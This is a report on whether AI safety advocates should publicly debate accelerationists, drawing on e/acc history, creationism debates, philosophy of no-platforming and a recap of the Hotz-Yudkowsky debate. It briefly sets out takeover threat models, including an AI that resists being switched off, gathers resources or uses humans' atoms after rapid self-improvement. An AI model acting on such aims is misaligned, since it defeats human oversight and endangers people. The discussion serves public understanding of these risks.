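# Whether AI Safety Advocates Should Publicly Debate Accelerationists

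## The dispute and the people in it

People who campaign on the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether to publicly debate people who want developers to build it as fast as possible. An advocate usually faces the question after being challenged to a debate, often on social media and sometimes with an offer of money. The advocate can accept, accept on conditions (such as a neutral moderator or a fixed topic), answer in writing, or ignore the challenge. Advocates who agree about AI itself have recommended quite different choices.

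In this report, an AI safety advocate is someone who argues in public that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction, and that governments or companies should slow it, regulate it or make it safe first. An accelerationist holds that developers should build AI as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for the fastest possible technological progress, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon co-founded under the name Beff Jezos. Many accelerationists have no connection to it.

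### What each side claims

The advocates argue that developers train an AI system to do well at tasks but have no reliable way to check what aims it ends up with. A system much more capable than its makers, with aims that differ from theirs, would have reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from stopping it, because both help with almost any aim. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI alignment company Conjecture, gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It will probably burst through the wall and run over the cats on its way to the machine. The robot also can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot has reason to prevent that too. This is the usual reply to people who say that someone could simply unplug a dangerous AI. The argument relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that a system's intelligence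 and its goals can vary independently, so a more intelligent system need not have better aims.

Advocates differ on p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira puts his at about 50% by 2050 in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. Advocates also differ on remedies. In 2023, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME* magazine an international treaty, backed by force, to restrict AI development. Shapira, defending that proposal against the critic John Alioto, described enforcement against a treaty violator "up to and including airstrikes" and denied that this was a call for violence. Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position. The charge of inciting violence recurs in the debates with accelerationists.

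The founders of e/acc start from Jeremy England's thermodynamic theory of the origin of life. They conclude that life serves the universe's tendency to increase entropy by using up energy, and that civilisation should therefore use ever more energy and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. They hope to do this mainly through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They consider the risk of extinction negligible, and argue that if it were not, many AIs competing in free markets would contain it better than a regulator could. They also think caution can do harm. An early episode of the podcast Moment of Zen, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, featured two of the founders while they were still anonymous and included segments on the hidden harm of emphasising downsides and on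 whether society would botch AI as it botched nuclear.

The e/acc manifesto also professes no particular allegiance to biological life, which causes much of the anger. Verdon expects intelligence to move into other forms as it spreads to the stars. Most people who call themselves e/acc apparently like the economics but reject this part. Surveys at the end of 2023 suggested that perhaps 15% of them would accept the loss of humanity. It is therefore not obvious what a debate with Verdon would be about. Yudkowsky remarked in December 2023 that he and Verdon did not seem to disagree about which actions cause which outcomes, only about whether the outcome was good. Readers more sympathetic to Verdon replied that this ignored the economic claim, which holds that markets would not produce a murderous AI and that such an AI would be a loss by e/acc's own standards.

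### The people, and the quarrel on Twitter

Verdon is a Canadian who worked on quantum computing at Google before co-founding Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, an AI research group, and then Conjecture. Yudkowsky is self-taught, has argued for about two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and co-wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Liron Shapira, who says debate is worth having, has built a show on it, Doom Debates, which he started in mid-2024. In *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, Shapira (2025) says an argument with Verdon and others in September 2023 helped convince him that debating AI doom was his calling.

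The earliest known reference to e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four authors who went by their Twitter handles. The movement became widely visible in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and people outside the field were forming their first opinions about large language models. Twitter, which became X that summer, suited the movement well because supporters could join by adding "e/acc" to their profiles, as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan did. Supporters called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", and many of those opponents were also on Twitter and replied.

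Three events late in the year brought the dispute to people who didn't know the online accounts involved. In October Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the British magazine Prospect took to mean that anyone who would slow AI has the blood of future generations on their hands. OpenAI's board then dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Prospect presented the episode as an apparent clash between doomers and accelerationists. In December *Forbes* revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. A reader commenting on *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a long commentary by a writer on the safety side, worried that tribal habits were setting in "on our end as well", meaning among safety advocates.

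Three years on, Verdon promotes much the same programme but puts more weight on who controls AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) describes his aim as AGI that arrives quickly and stays beyond the control of any single corporation or government. His July 2026 interview with the podcaster Steve Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, had chapters on e/acc's physics, on doomers and the centralisation of power, and on proposals to pause AI.

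The e/acc label now covers a smaller part of the opposition, though. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several technology executives backed the kind of deregulation e/acc had called for, and one of them, Zynga founder Mark Pincus, invoked the movement by name. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for American public radio, presents a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on Twitter that September against people who warn about AI. It argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks and had won over several politicians and even the White House. Johnston opposes that campaign but concedes that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI too. If Johnston's account is even roughly right, an advocate who ignores e/acc in late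 2026 still faces accelerationism, which has backers with far more reach than a pseudonymous account had in 2022.

### Four kinds of opponent

The leaders of e/acc itself, such as Verdon and his co-founder Bayeslord, have a movement to promote and followers watching how they do. They are also selective about opponents. Verdon backed out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in 2023 and declined one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, even after Patel offered to stream it live without a moderator. Shapira complains that Verdon has refused to debate him ever since their one encounter.

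Other accelerationists have their own arguments. When Shapira asked the blogger Lumpenspace whether he was on "Team Beff Jezos", he said he did not think so, because he cares little about thermodynamics and a great deal about intelligence and evolution. He rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks that the more intelligent a creature is, the more it pursues intelligence itself, and that anything pursuing something else will lose the competition. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that no biological humans will remain within about two generations, and a chance close to zero that nothing of value will remain. The programmer George Hotz, who argued in 2023 that AI capabilities would be spread widely and stay under human control, also roughly fits this group. Andreessen is a borderline case, since he wrote his own manifesto but also once used the e/acc label.

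Sceptics doubt the risk, which is different from wanting faster AI development. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira reports that the economist Robin Hanson puts p(doom) below 1%. The distinction is less clear in Hanson's case, because Shapira elsewhere calls him the champion of the view that AI successors would count as our descendants and that this is fine. A low p(doom) can reflect either confidence that humans will survive or a narrow idea of what counts as doom, and a debater needs to find out which.

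The last kind is the anonymous provocateur. In 2026 someone using the name 47fucb4r8c69323 (47F for short), who claimed to direct an AI lab, paid Yudkowsky $10,000 for a debate on Shapira's show and opened by announcing that he forfeited. A reader's comment on the newsletter defenderofthebasic said that 47F never intended a real debate and that Yudkowsky took it no more seriously than 47F did. 47F had no record of stated views and no following to lose. Beff Jezos had both during his more than a year of pseudonymity, so anonymity alone does not set this kind apart.

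Advice about debating one of these people can be bad advice about another, so a claim that debating accelerationists works, or that it backfires, means little unless it is clear which accelerationists are meant. Hanson had a reputation as a thinker long before anyone debated him about chatbots, so an advocate who declines to meet him withholds very little, whereas a provocateur may have no audience except the one the advocate brings. Lumpenspace gave numbers and a reason for them, which lets an opponent look for the *crux*, a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Somebody with no settled thesis has no crux to find. Even an advocate who urged colleagues in 2023 to ignore e/acc made an exception for other accelerationists.

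### What counts as a debate

In a debate, two people defend opposing positions live before an audience and can question each other. An interviewer asks a guest questions but has no duty to object to the answers. Verdon's appearances with Reason and Hsu were interviews, as was his conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023, a few weeks after *Forbes* named him. Refusing to debate does not prevent such interviews, in which the guest's claims may meet no informed opposition.

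A written exchange gives each side time to check facts and leaves a text that others can quote accurately. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether AI would improve itself in a sudden leap. Hanson and Shapira debated the same arguments aloud in 2024. Quarrels on social media are also written but have few of these advantages, because the posts are short, nobody moderates, and bystanders join in.

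Verdon and Leahy dealt with each other both on stage and on Twitter, so they offer a fairly clean comparison of the two settings. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* found Verdon civil on stage but combative on Twitter soon afterwards, where he accused Leahy of calling for violence. Its author plainly dislikes Verdon's online manner, which makes the praise for his conduct on stage more credible. Shapira and Lumpenspace, who also knew each other mainly from arguments on Twitter, agreed at the start of their recorded conversation that talking face to face would probably go better. So a bad experience with an e/acc supporter on Twitter is weak evidence about how a moderated debate with the same person would go.

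Some events fall between these types. In September 2023, several e/acc speakers took turns arguing against Shapira in an X Space, a live audio room on the social network. On Doom Debates he often both hosts and debates, though he only moderated when Yudkowsky debated 47F.

### The arguments and the debates

Advocates who would decline to debate say that sharing a stage gives an accelerationist *standing*, meaning that the audience comes to see the person's views as worth hearing. They also say that live debate rewards aggression, so the worse argument can win. Advocates who would accept say that debate reaches the *uncommitted audience*, listeners with no firm view on AI risk, who may otherwise hear only the accelerationist. They add that questioning someone in front of an audience exposes bad arguments that go unexposed on social media.

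All four are claims about what happens on a stage and in the minds of the people watching, and nobody can settle them by being right about AI. Much of the evidence specific to this dispute comes from a small number of encounters:

- **2023, before December:** Verdon and Bayeslord, both still anonymous, with Nathan Labenz and two other speakers on Moment of Zen.
- **2023:** George Hotz and Connor Leahy on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk.
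- **2023:** George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- **September 2023:** Liron Shapira against Verdon, Bayeslord and other e/acc figures in an X Space.
- **Early 2024:** Connor Leahy and Verdon, with a moderator who hardly intervened.
- **Mid-2024:** Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira, for two hours.
- **2026:** Lumpenspace and Liron Shapira on Doom Debates, in the weeks after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house.
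- **May 2026:** 47F and Eliezer Yudkowsky on Doom Debates, with Shapira moderating.

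## Whether debating opponents gives them standing

Advocates who turn down debates with accelerationists often say that accepting would make the opponent look more important than he is. The objection has four parts:

1. The opponent has little standing with the audience to begin with.
2. Appearing on the same stage is a sign to the audience that both views merit a hearing.
3. Listeners respond to that sign, for example by taking the opponent more seriously, following him or giving him money.
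4. The opponent's gain is worth more than whatever the debate achieves.

Concern about giving an opponent standing justifies refusing a debate only if all four conditions hold. An opponent who is already famous has little standing left to gain, and listeners who don't see the debate as a sign of standing won't give him any. Even if he would gain standing, the debate may be worth holding if it persuades enough people.

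### An exchange in 2023

In a 2023 online discussion, a psychologist asked effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, for intellectually and morally serious critiques of e/acc, because a smallish group of its supporters was strongly influencing the argument about extinction on Twitter. One commenter replied that effective altruists already spent too much time on e/acc and should generally ignore it more. The commenter thought that e/acc's arguments were unusually bad and probably came from an unusual amount of motivated reasoning, and that the group was neither powerful nor persuasive. The commenter still thought it important to engage with some other accelerationists.

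Another participant had been inclined to agree but pointed out that e/acc's outreach had recently begun to work. The chief executive of the software company Notion and the president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, now identified as e/acc. The participant wrote that silence might slow the movement's growth, but might also let e/acc persuade people who would have decided against it if they had heard a strong counter-argument.

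The two disagreed less than it seems. The person who replied conceded that attention from advocates may help e/acc grow, which is most of the standing argument. They disagreed about how many persuadable people would hear from e/acc anyway. While few people have heard of the movement, answering it mainly introduces it to them. But once the head of Y Combinator has put the label on his profile, many founders will come across it whatever advocates do. It matters less than the first commenter supposed that e/acc's arguments are bad, because a bad argument that persuades people still needs an answer. The two executives are only modest evidence for the reply, because they show that e/acc was reaching influential people but not that a debate would have changed their minds.

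Someone else in the discussion asked what e/acc had achieved. The reply was that it had achieved little beyond some influence on Twitter, but that its arguments resembled those of more influential people such as Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. This suggests that an advocate could answer the shared arguments without bringing up e/acc, by debating someone like LeCun, who already had plenty of standing. Neither side of the exchange mentioned this option.

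### How accelerationists gained power

It was fair to describe e/acc supporters as "not powerful" in 2023, apart from a few executives, but that soon stopped being true of accelerationists in general. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. That summer Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

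By 2026 opponents of state regulation also had a lot of campaign money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network's backers want a single federal law to override state rules, and argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Not all of them would call themselves accelerationists, but Andreessen had once used the e/acc label. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs also aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed state AI rules.

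Both accelerationists and their opponents had become powerful by the 2026 midterms. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the election spending to divisions within the AI industry over what the future should look like. By Gage's count, the super PACs on what she calls the Tech Right had spent $27.9 million by 6 November 2026, while those run by AI safety groups and by populist critics of AI had spent $44.4 million.

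The November elections then went badly for the industry's side. A week before, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that super PACs had already changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported had lost. Gage found that all 11 candidates targeted by two populist groups also lost, and that voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

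Not all of this should be credited to AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Democrats won nearly everywhere, so Republicans backed by AI money were likely to lose with or without it. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is compatible with Hashim's judgement, since many of those voters may have chosen the same party anyway. Hashim still expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely.

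The defeat does not bring back the situation of 2023. Andreessen and Horowitz can pay for another campaign, and by Johnston's account, the September attacks on people who warn about AI had won over the White House. Debates with safety advocates probably produced none of this power. It came from money and office, which advocates could not have withheld by refusing to debate. A debate in 2026 would give Andreessen almost nothing he lacks. Verdon's case is less clear, but he had already given Lex Fridman a long interview before he debated Leahy. People like 47F, and e/acc supporters known only to their followers, do still lack standing.

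### What biologists decided about creationists

The argument that debate gives opponents standing is much older than e/acc. Biologists developed it in response to young-earth creationists, who believe that God made the world within roughly the last 10,000 years and who often challenge scientists to debates. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins said of them in a 2013 interview that "they've won the moment you agree to have a debate at all". He said they want "the oxygen of respectability". The Christian Post's *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists* quotes him crediting the point to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Dawkins expected creationists to lose the argument but gain from the debate anyway, because the audience would conclude that scientists disagree about evolution.

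*One Side Can Be Wrong* (Dawkins and Coyne, 2005) argues that science lessons should not include intelligent design, the view that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. Dawkins regularly set his Oxford students essays on disputed questions, and the article lists about a dozen real disputes in evolutionary biology that he and Coyne would like students to argue over. They excluded intelligent design because its supporters had published no research of their own and only listed supposed gaps in evolutionary theory, as if every gap were evidence for a designer. The article is about classrooms, but the same condition applies to public debates, where refusing to treat a question as open is reasonable if it has been settled.

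Eugenie Scott, who ran the National Center for Science Education for almost three decades, gave the same advice for different reasons. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) focuses more on who attends the debates than on respectability. Creationists usually organised them, often in religious settings, and brought supporters by the busload. Scott compared the visiting scientist to the team that used to lose to the Harlem Globetrotters, whose occasional good shots nobody noticed. The audience went home more enthusiastic, and some then put pressure on the local biology teacher. She also thought that evolution takes too long to explain in a format where the opponent can make a dozen false claims in a few minutes.

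Scott turned down every formal debate, but she often appeared with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt and ask follow-up questions. Her later article, *Confronting Creationism* (Scott, 2004), mentions appearances on the national programmes *Firing Line* and *Crossfire*. This suggests she was concerned more with audiences and formats than with lending creationists respectability, which national television would have done even more than a debate. The article sets conditions for accepting debates rather than ruling them out. The setting should be neutral, the format should force the creationist to defend specific claims, and the topic should never be whether evolution is sound science. She also recommended written debates, but warned that it was getting harder to find creationists willing to take part.

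Refusing to debate also has a drawback, which Scott thought was small. Creationists would say that scientists were afraid, but only to their own supporters or in a letter to a local newspaper that readers would soon forget. That was probably right in 1994. A refusal on Twitter, however, reaches all of the challenger's followers at once, and anyone can find it years later. Safety advocates themselves use refusals against their opponents, as Shapira does with Verdon's.

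Some people accepted Gould's argument and debated anyway. A contributor to Skeptic magazine agreed at the last minute to debate the creationist Kent Hovind, although the local sceptics' group had urged him not to. He wrote that Gould and Dawkins were right that there was no real debate to be had.

### Bill Nye and Ken Ham

The best-known test of the biologists' rule took place on 4 February 2014, when Bill Nye, who had presented a popular children's science programme, debated Ken Ham at Ham's Creation Museum in Kentucky. Ham had challenged Nye after a video of him criticising creationism spread online. Nye put him off for months, then accepted on terms close to Scott's, except that the setting was not neutral. Salon's *Bill Nye* (2014), drawing on Nye's own essay, reports that he insisted on debating whether creation was a viable model of origins, so that the debate would examine creationism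 rather than evolution. He also flew to California, where Scott and her staff coached him.

By most accounts Nye won. In an online poll by a Christian website, 92% of more than 37,000 respondents said so. Anyone could vote, so the poll doesn't show what the whole audience thought, but the result is striking because the site's readers are largely religious. Some scientists who had opposed the debate changed their minds. In *We were wrong about Bill Nye* (2014), on the blog Violent Metaphors, Jennifer Raff wrote that she had shared the common worry about giving creationists unwarranted credibility, but that she and her colleagues had overlooked Nye's experience as an entertainer, which few scientists have. She doubted that he had changed any minds in the hall but hoped he had more effect on people watching online.

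Ham may still have gained from the debate. His organisation, Answers in Genesis, was trying to build a full-size replica of Noah's ark. A month before the debate, GBH's *Funding could dry up for Kentucky's Noah's Ark theme park* (2014) reported that the organisation had sold $26.5 million of bonds and needed to sell another $29 million by 6 February, or it would have to start redeeming those already sold. On 27 February Ham announced that he had enough money to begin construction. He said in a webcast, which the Associated Press (2014) covered, that the debate had encouraged more supporters to get involved. Nye told the agency he hoped the project would go out of business.

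The debate's role in raising the money is less certain than either side made it sound. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who had warned Nye beforehand, took the announcement as proof of the connection in *I was prescient! Bill Nye and the Ark Park* (2014), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Several of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that sales seemed to have jumped in the last days of February, not after the debate, and that Answers in Genesis had admitted buying some of the bonds itself. Ham himself had denied the connection in February, the day after his announcement, saying in The Christian Post's *Bill Nye Says He Hopes Ken Ham's Ark Encounter Project 'Goes Out of Business'* that registration for the bonds had closed before the debate, so it could not have brought in new buyers. According to a press release reported by Baptist Press, the debate had prompted some people who were already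 registered to finish the complicated paperwork, which would reconcile his statements. That is the most believable version, but it rests on Ham's word and gives no amount.

If it is right, the debate made Ham's existing supporters more active, as Scott had warned. There is no sign that it led the wider public to regard creationism as a scientific position, as Dawkins had warned, and most people who gave an opinion thought Ham had lost. Ham did get a great deal of attention, with Answers in Genesis claiming 7 million viewers for the live stream. Nye had expected about as much notice as a college appearance would get, according to Christian Today's *Bill Nye vs Ken Ham* (2014), and then found that creationists "promoted it like crazy".

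The case suggests that an AI safety advocate should ask who owns the venue and what the host is raising money for. The X Space where a series of e/acc speakers debated Shapira in 2023 was something like Ham's museum. A debate on Doom Debates mostly promotes that show.

### Invitations as evidence

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) tries to explain why a person's being on a stage should affect anyone's beliefs. He distinguishes evidence for a claim from *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how far to trust a person's belief or judgement. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out £34 each while the other gets £36. Neither has learned anything new about the prices, but both should be less confident in their answers, because each knows that the other is about as good at arithmetic. An invitation to speak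 at a university is also higher-order evidence. The university has chosen the speaker over many other people, which is some evidence that she knows her subject and means what she says.

Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, argues that listeners can reasonably treat an invitation to speak as evidence of the speaker's credibility. When the speaker is wrong, the invitation therefore gives people a good reason to take a false view more seriously. An opponent cannot easily undo this effect. A scientist on the same stage can refute what a climate sceptic says about warming, but the audience still knows that a university thought the sceptic worth inviting. Levy concludes that people may reasonably decide not to create such evidence where it would mislead.

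This is the best available defence of the claim that a shared stage is a sign of merit, but it also limits the claim. The strength of the evidence depends on how prestigious and selective the venue is. On Levy's account, people who select themselves get no credit, and someone on a soapbox in Hyde Park may even look like a crank. An X Space is much closer to a soapbox than to a lecture hall, and most podcasts that have hosted AI debates are somewhere in between.

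Levy says that an invitation is much weaker evidence of a speaker's credibility if the audience learns that the speaker had made a large donation to the university. Similarly, viewers who knew that 47F had paid $10,000 for his debate with Yudkowsky had little reason to think that Yudkowsky had chosen him on merit.

Levy writes about standing conferred by institutions, while in this dispute it is usually said to come from the other debater. But agreeing to debate someone is also a kind of selection. When a well-known researcher debates a pseudonymous account, listeners may infer that the account has said something worth answering. The inference is stronger the more famous the advocate is and the more challenges he is known to refuse. By that reasoning, Yudkowsky has more reason to be selective than a little-known advocate, who can debate almost anyone without conferring much standing.

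When a reader objected that people who are refused a platform present themselves as persecuted truth-tellers, Levy agreed that this was a real risk, since exclusion can also serve as higher-order evidence. He said that whether a platform or exclusion confers more legitimacy was partly an empirical question, and that the answer might differ from issue to issue. His theory describes what listeners may reasonably infer. Experiments can test how much they actually infer, including those on *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favors one.

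### Debating someone you know is wrong

Another philosopher, Jeremy Fantl, thinks that being open-minded towards an argument is sometimes a mistake. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) defines this open-mindedness as being willing to lose some confidence if, after spending time on the argument, you find every step compelling and cannot locate a flaw. He reasons that if you know a conclusion is false, you know that any argument for it is misleading, even one you can't fault. You should disregard arguments that you know are misleading, so you should not engage with them open-mindedly. He means this to cover controversial subjects such as vaccines and global warming.

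That still leaves closed-minded engagement, in which you argue with someone with no intention of changing your own mind. Fantl allows it when it would do some good, such as convincing an audience. But he warns that people who hide their closed-mindedness are deceiving their opponent, and that those who admit it will probably come across as condescending and persuade nobody.

A public debate largely avoids the danger of deception, because nobody in the audience thinks Leahy or Verdon came to have his mind changed. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, notes that Fantl sees nothing wrong with arguing in formal settings where nobody can tell how open-minded a speaker is. Condescension is harder to avoid, particularly for an advocate who has already said that his opponents are not worth debating.

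McCormick is more hopeful than Fantl about this kind of engagement. She thinks the spread of a false and harmful belief is a good reason to engage with some of the people who hold it. She would consider, among other things, the believer's motives and how far the belief might spread. Bad faith weakens the case for engaging. Her criteria favour debating Lumpenspace, who gave reasons for his views, over 47F, who forfeited in his opening remarks. They also make accelerationism a better target now than in 2023, because it has spread much further.

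Fantl's argument helps only an advocate who *knows* that the accelerationist is wrong, and many advocates don't claim to. Shapira, for example, puts the probability of catastrophe at about 50%, so he can't say he knows that humanity will not survive rapid AI development. He might claim to know something narrower, such as that Verdon has no good grounds for calling the risk negligible. But on most other disputed points, such as whether competing AIs would keep each other in check, an advocate this uncertain should be willing to learn from the other side.

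John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if people never discuss it fully and without fear. He thought people must hear an opponent's case from someone who believes it and will do their utmost for it, not just from their own teachers. Even if experts handle the replies, he argued, nobody can tell whether a reply is satisfactory unless the objector gets a chance to show that it isn't.

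Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, but not for natural science. One of his examples was phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. He says we don't understand our grounds for believing in oxygen until someone has shown why the phlogiston theory cannot be true. Dawkins and Coyne use the same theory to make nearly the opposite point, citing it as something that plainly does not deserve equal time in a physics class. The two positions are compatible if Mill means how people come to understand a subject and Dawkins and Coyne mean how much time to spend on it.

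Mill's argument gives advocates a good reason to listen to more than one accelerationist. An advocate who had only answered Verdon's thermodynamic arguments would be unprepared for Lumpenspace, whose objection concerns the orthogonality thesis. But Mill's argument doesn't oblige any particular advocate to take part in any particular debate. Accelerationists are free to publish, and a careful written reply would meet most of what Mill asks for. His point about objectors counts against the blanket advice to ignore accelerationists, because if every advocate followed it, nobody would find out which standard replies fail.

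### Where the comparison with creationism fails

Gould and Dawkins could say that there was no real debate about evolution because practically every biologist agreed with them. AI experts are divided about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the research behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun dismisses the idea. Because experts do disagree, a debate that suggests both views merit a hearing does not mislead its audience in the way that Levy fears. This depends on the proposition, however. A debate about whether the universe wants humanity to use more energy might well give a false impression of what physicists think.

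The case for *no-platforming*, or refusing certain people a chance to speak, does not depend entirely on whether a question is settled. *Not up for debate* (2026), a paper on the practice in universities, finds some reasons for it on unsettled questions and some against it on settled ones. An advocate could therefore admit that the experts are divided and still refuse to debate an accelerationist, for instance because that person argues in bad faith. Unlike the biologists' rule, which covered a whole position, this reason applies only to an individual.

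Biologists were also defending a view that universities, journals and textbooks already accepted. Scott told scientists not to bother defending evolution on stage because anyone could learn about it in a library or a college course. Biologists lost very little by declining to debate. AI safety advocates are seeking support for restrictions that mostly don't exist yet, and they have fewer other ways to reach people, although the money they raised for the midterms has narrowed that difference.

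Safety advocates have lacked standing themselves. For years, most people who had heard of Yudkowsky's views thought of them as science fiction. He had no degree and no academic post when Hanson, an economics professor, argued with him at length in 2008. By the standing argument, Hanson should have ignored him. This doesn't prove the argument wrong, since most fringe views are fringe for good reason and Hanson may have had good judgement about which one to engage with. But an advocate who refuses to debate someone needs a reason beyond low standing for thinking that the person's views don't deserve attention, and has to be able to give it.

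Levy observes that creationists also sought out famous scientists so that they could later say they had debated them. If e/acc's leaders wanted to debate safety advocates for the same reason, they would accept whenever a prominent one was available. Verdon did debate Leahy, so he evidently sees some value in it, but he has turned down chances to debate Hendrycks and Shapira, which he would not do if he thought he won merely by turning up.

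How much an opponent gains from a debate probably depends most on who brings the audience. When Yudkowsky debates an anonymous account, nearly everyone watching has come for Yudkowsky, and the account gets a hearing it could not have got alone. When Leahy debates Verdon, each has followers who would not otherwise have listened to the other, so the advocate gains an audience too. If an advocate could get Andreessen to debate, the advocate would gain most of the standing, and Andreessen would have the same reason to decline that Dawkins gave for refusing to debate creationists.

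## Whether debate exposes weak arguments

Advocates who debate accelerationists, knowing that this may raise their opponents' standing, usually hope that questioning them in front of an audience will expose weaknesses in arguments that nobody challenges properly on social media.

A debate exposes a claim if a listener can tell, from the exchange alone, that the speaker abandoned the claim, contradicted it or left it undefended. A speaker abandons a claim by admitting that it is false or by retreating to a weaker one. He contradicts it by saying something that cannot be true if the claim is, and leaves it undefended if he only repeats himself or changes the subject when his opponent asks for a reason. To notice any of these, the listener only has to pay attention and remember what was said.

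A debater can expose an opponent's weak argument and still lose, because the opponent may charm the audience or have the better case overall. Opponents hardly ever change their minds on stage. Debate can also make an argument look weaker than it is, because a speaker with no reply ready after an hour of talking may have a good one the next morning.

### Yudkowsky and Hotz, August 2023

George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes on YouTube, with Dwarkesh Patel moderating lightly. Hotz began by accepting the orthogonality thesis and agreeing that AIs could improve themselves. He denied that an AI could rapidly reach overwhelming intelligence on a server farm, a leap that people in the field call *foom*, and then kill everyone with microscopic machines made of diamond. He called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky answered that his argument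 did not require such a rapid leap, only that an AI get far enough ahead of humanity, and he asked Hotz how large a gap would be fatal.

Hotz came close to answering a few minutes later. He asked whether humanity would be dead if aliens turned up, and Yudkowsky said it depended on the aliens, giving an unknown species perhaps a 5% chance of being nice. Hotz had only meant to ask whether they would be *able* to kill us, and Yudkowsky agreed that they would. Hotz then said that if the intelligences were billions of times smarter than humanity, "yeah, we're in trouble". Listeners could now tell that both men thought a large enough gap in intelligence would be dangerous, but disagreed about whether and how soon one would develop.

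Hotz's claim about timing fared worse, because he softened it after one question. He said there would be no superintelligence within ten years. When Yudkowsky asked how he knew, Hotz conceded that predictions are hard and said that AIs might surpass humans at every task within ten years, including designing AI and manipulating people, though fifty years would not surprise him either. He may have had a higher bar in mind for superintelligence, but he did not say what it was.

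Yudkowsky made concessions too. He confirmed that he wanted international control over AI chips and would accept whatever restrictions he could get, and he agreed with Hotz that such a control centre sounded terrifying. He also agreed that killing every human with a bioweapon would be difficult.

About half an hour into the debate, Yudkowsky explained why an AI might use the atoms in people's bodies for something else. Hotz replied that he would fight back, alongside other humans and his own AI, so an AI would go for something easier, such as Jupiter. Fifteen minutes later, he said that AIs might come back for us once they had taken the other planets and built a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures its energy, but he saw no reason to worry before then. The conversation then moved on to whether AIs would fight each other.

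Half an hour later, Patel again asked why the AIs wouldn't kill Hotz, even if they built Dyson spheres first. Hotz said that this would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth does not work that way. Hotz said that self-replicating machines were a pipe dream, and Yudkowsky offered bacteria as a counterexample. Hotz asked whether the AIs would use biology instead of silicon, and Yudkowsky said that they obviously wouldn't stay with silicon. Hotz called this crazy and said it was not the standard foom story. Yudkowsky replied that it described what would happen after foom.

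In those three minutes or so, a listener could hear Hotz abandon his claim that AIs would leave people alone and say instead that they would leave *him* alone. Yudkowsky had let this go, so the moderator had to bring it out. The claim about self-replication also looked weak for a moment, but Hotz's next question was fair. Bacteria prove that living cells can copy themselves, but not that an AI could build machines that do. After that, the two kept repeating their arguments.

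Hotz mostly raised challenges while Yudkowsky defended a fixed position, so the audience learned more about weak points in Yudkowsky's case than in Hotz's. Hotz seemed to think that ruling out any step in Yudkowsky's chain of events would show that humanity was safe. Whether that is right depends on how many routes to catastrophe the argument includes. If a catastrophe requires five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and ruling out one step reduces it to zero. But if there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 33% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%, and ruling out one route still leaves a chance of about 55%.

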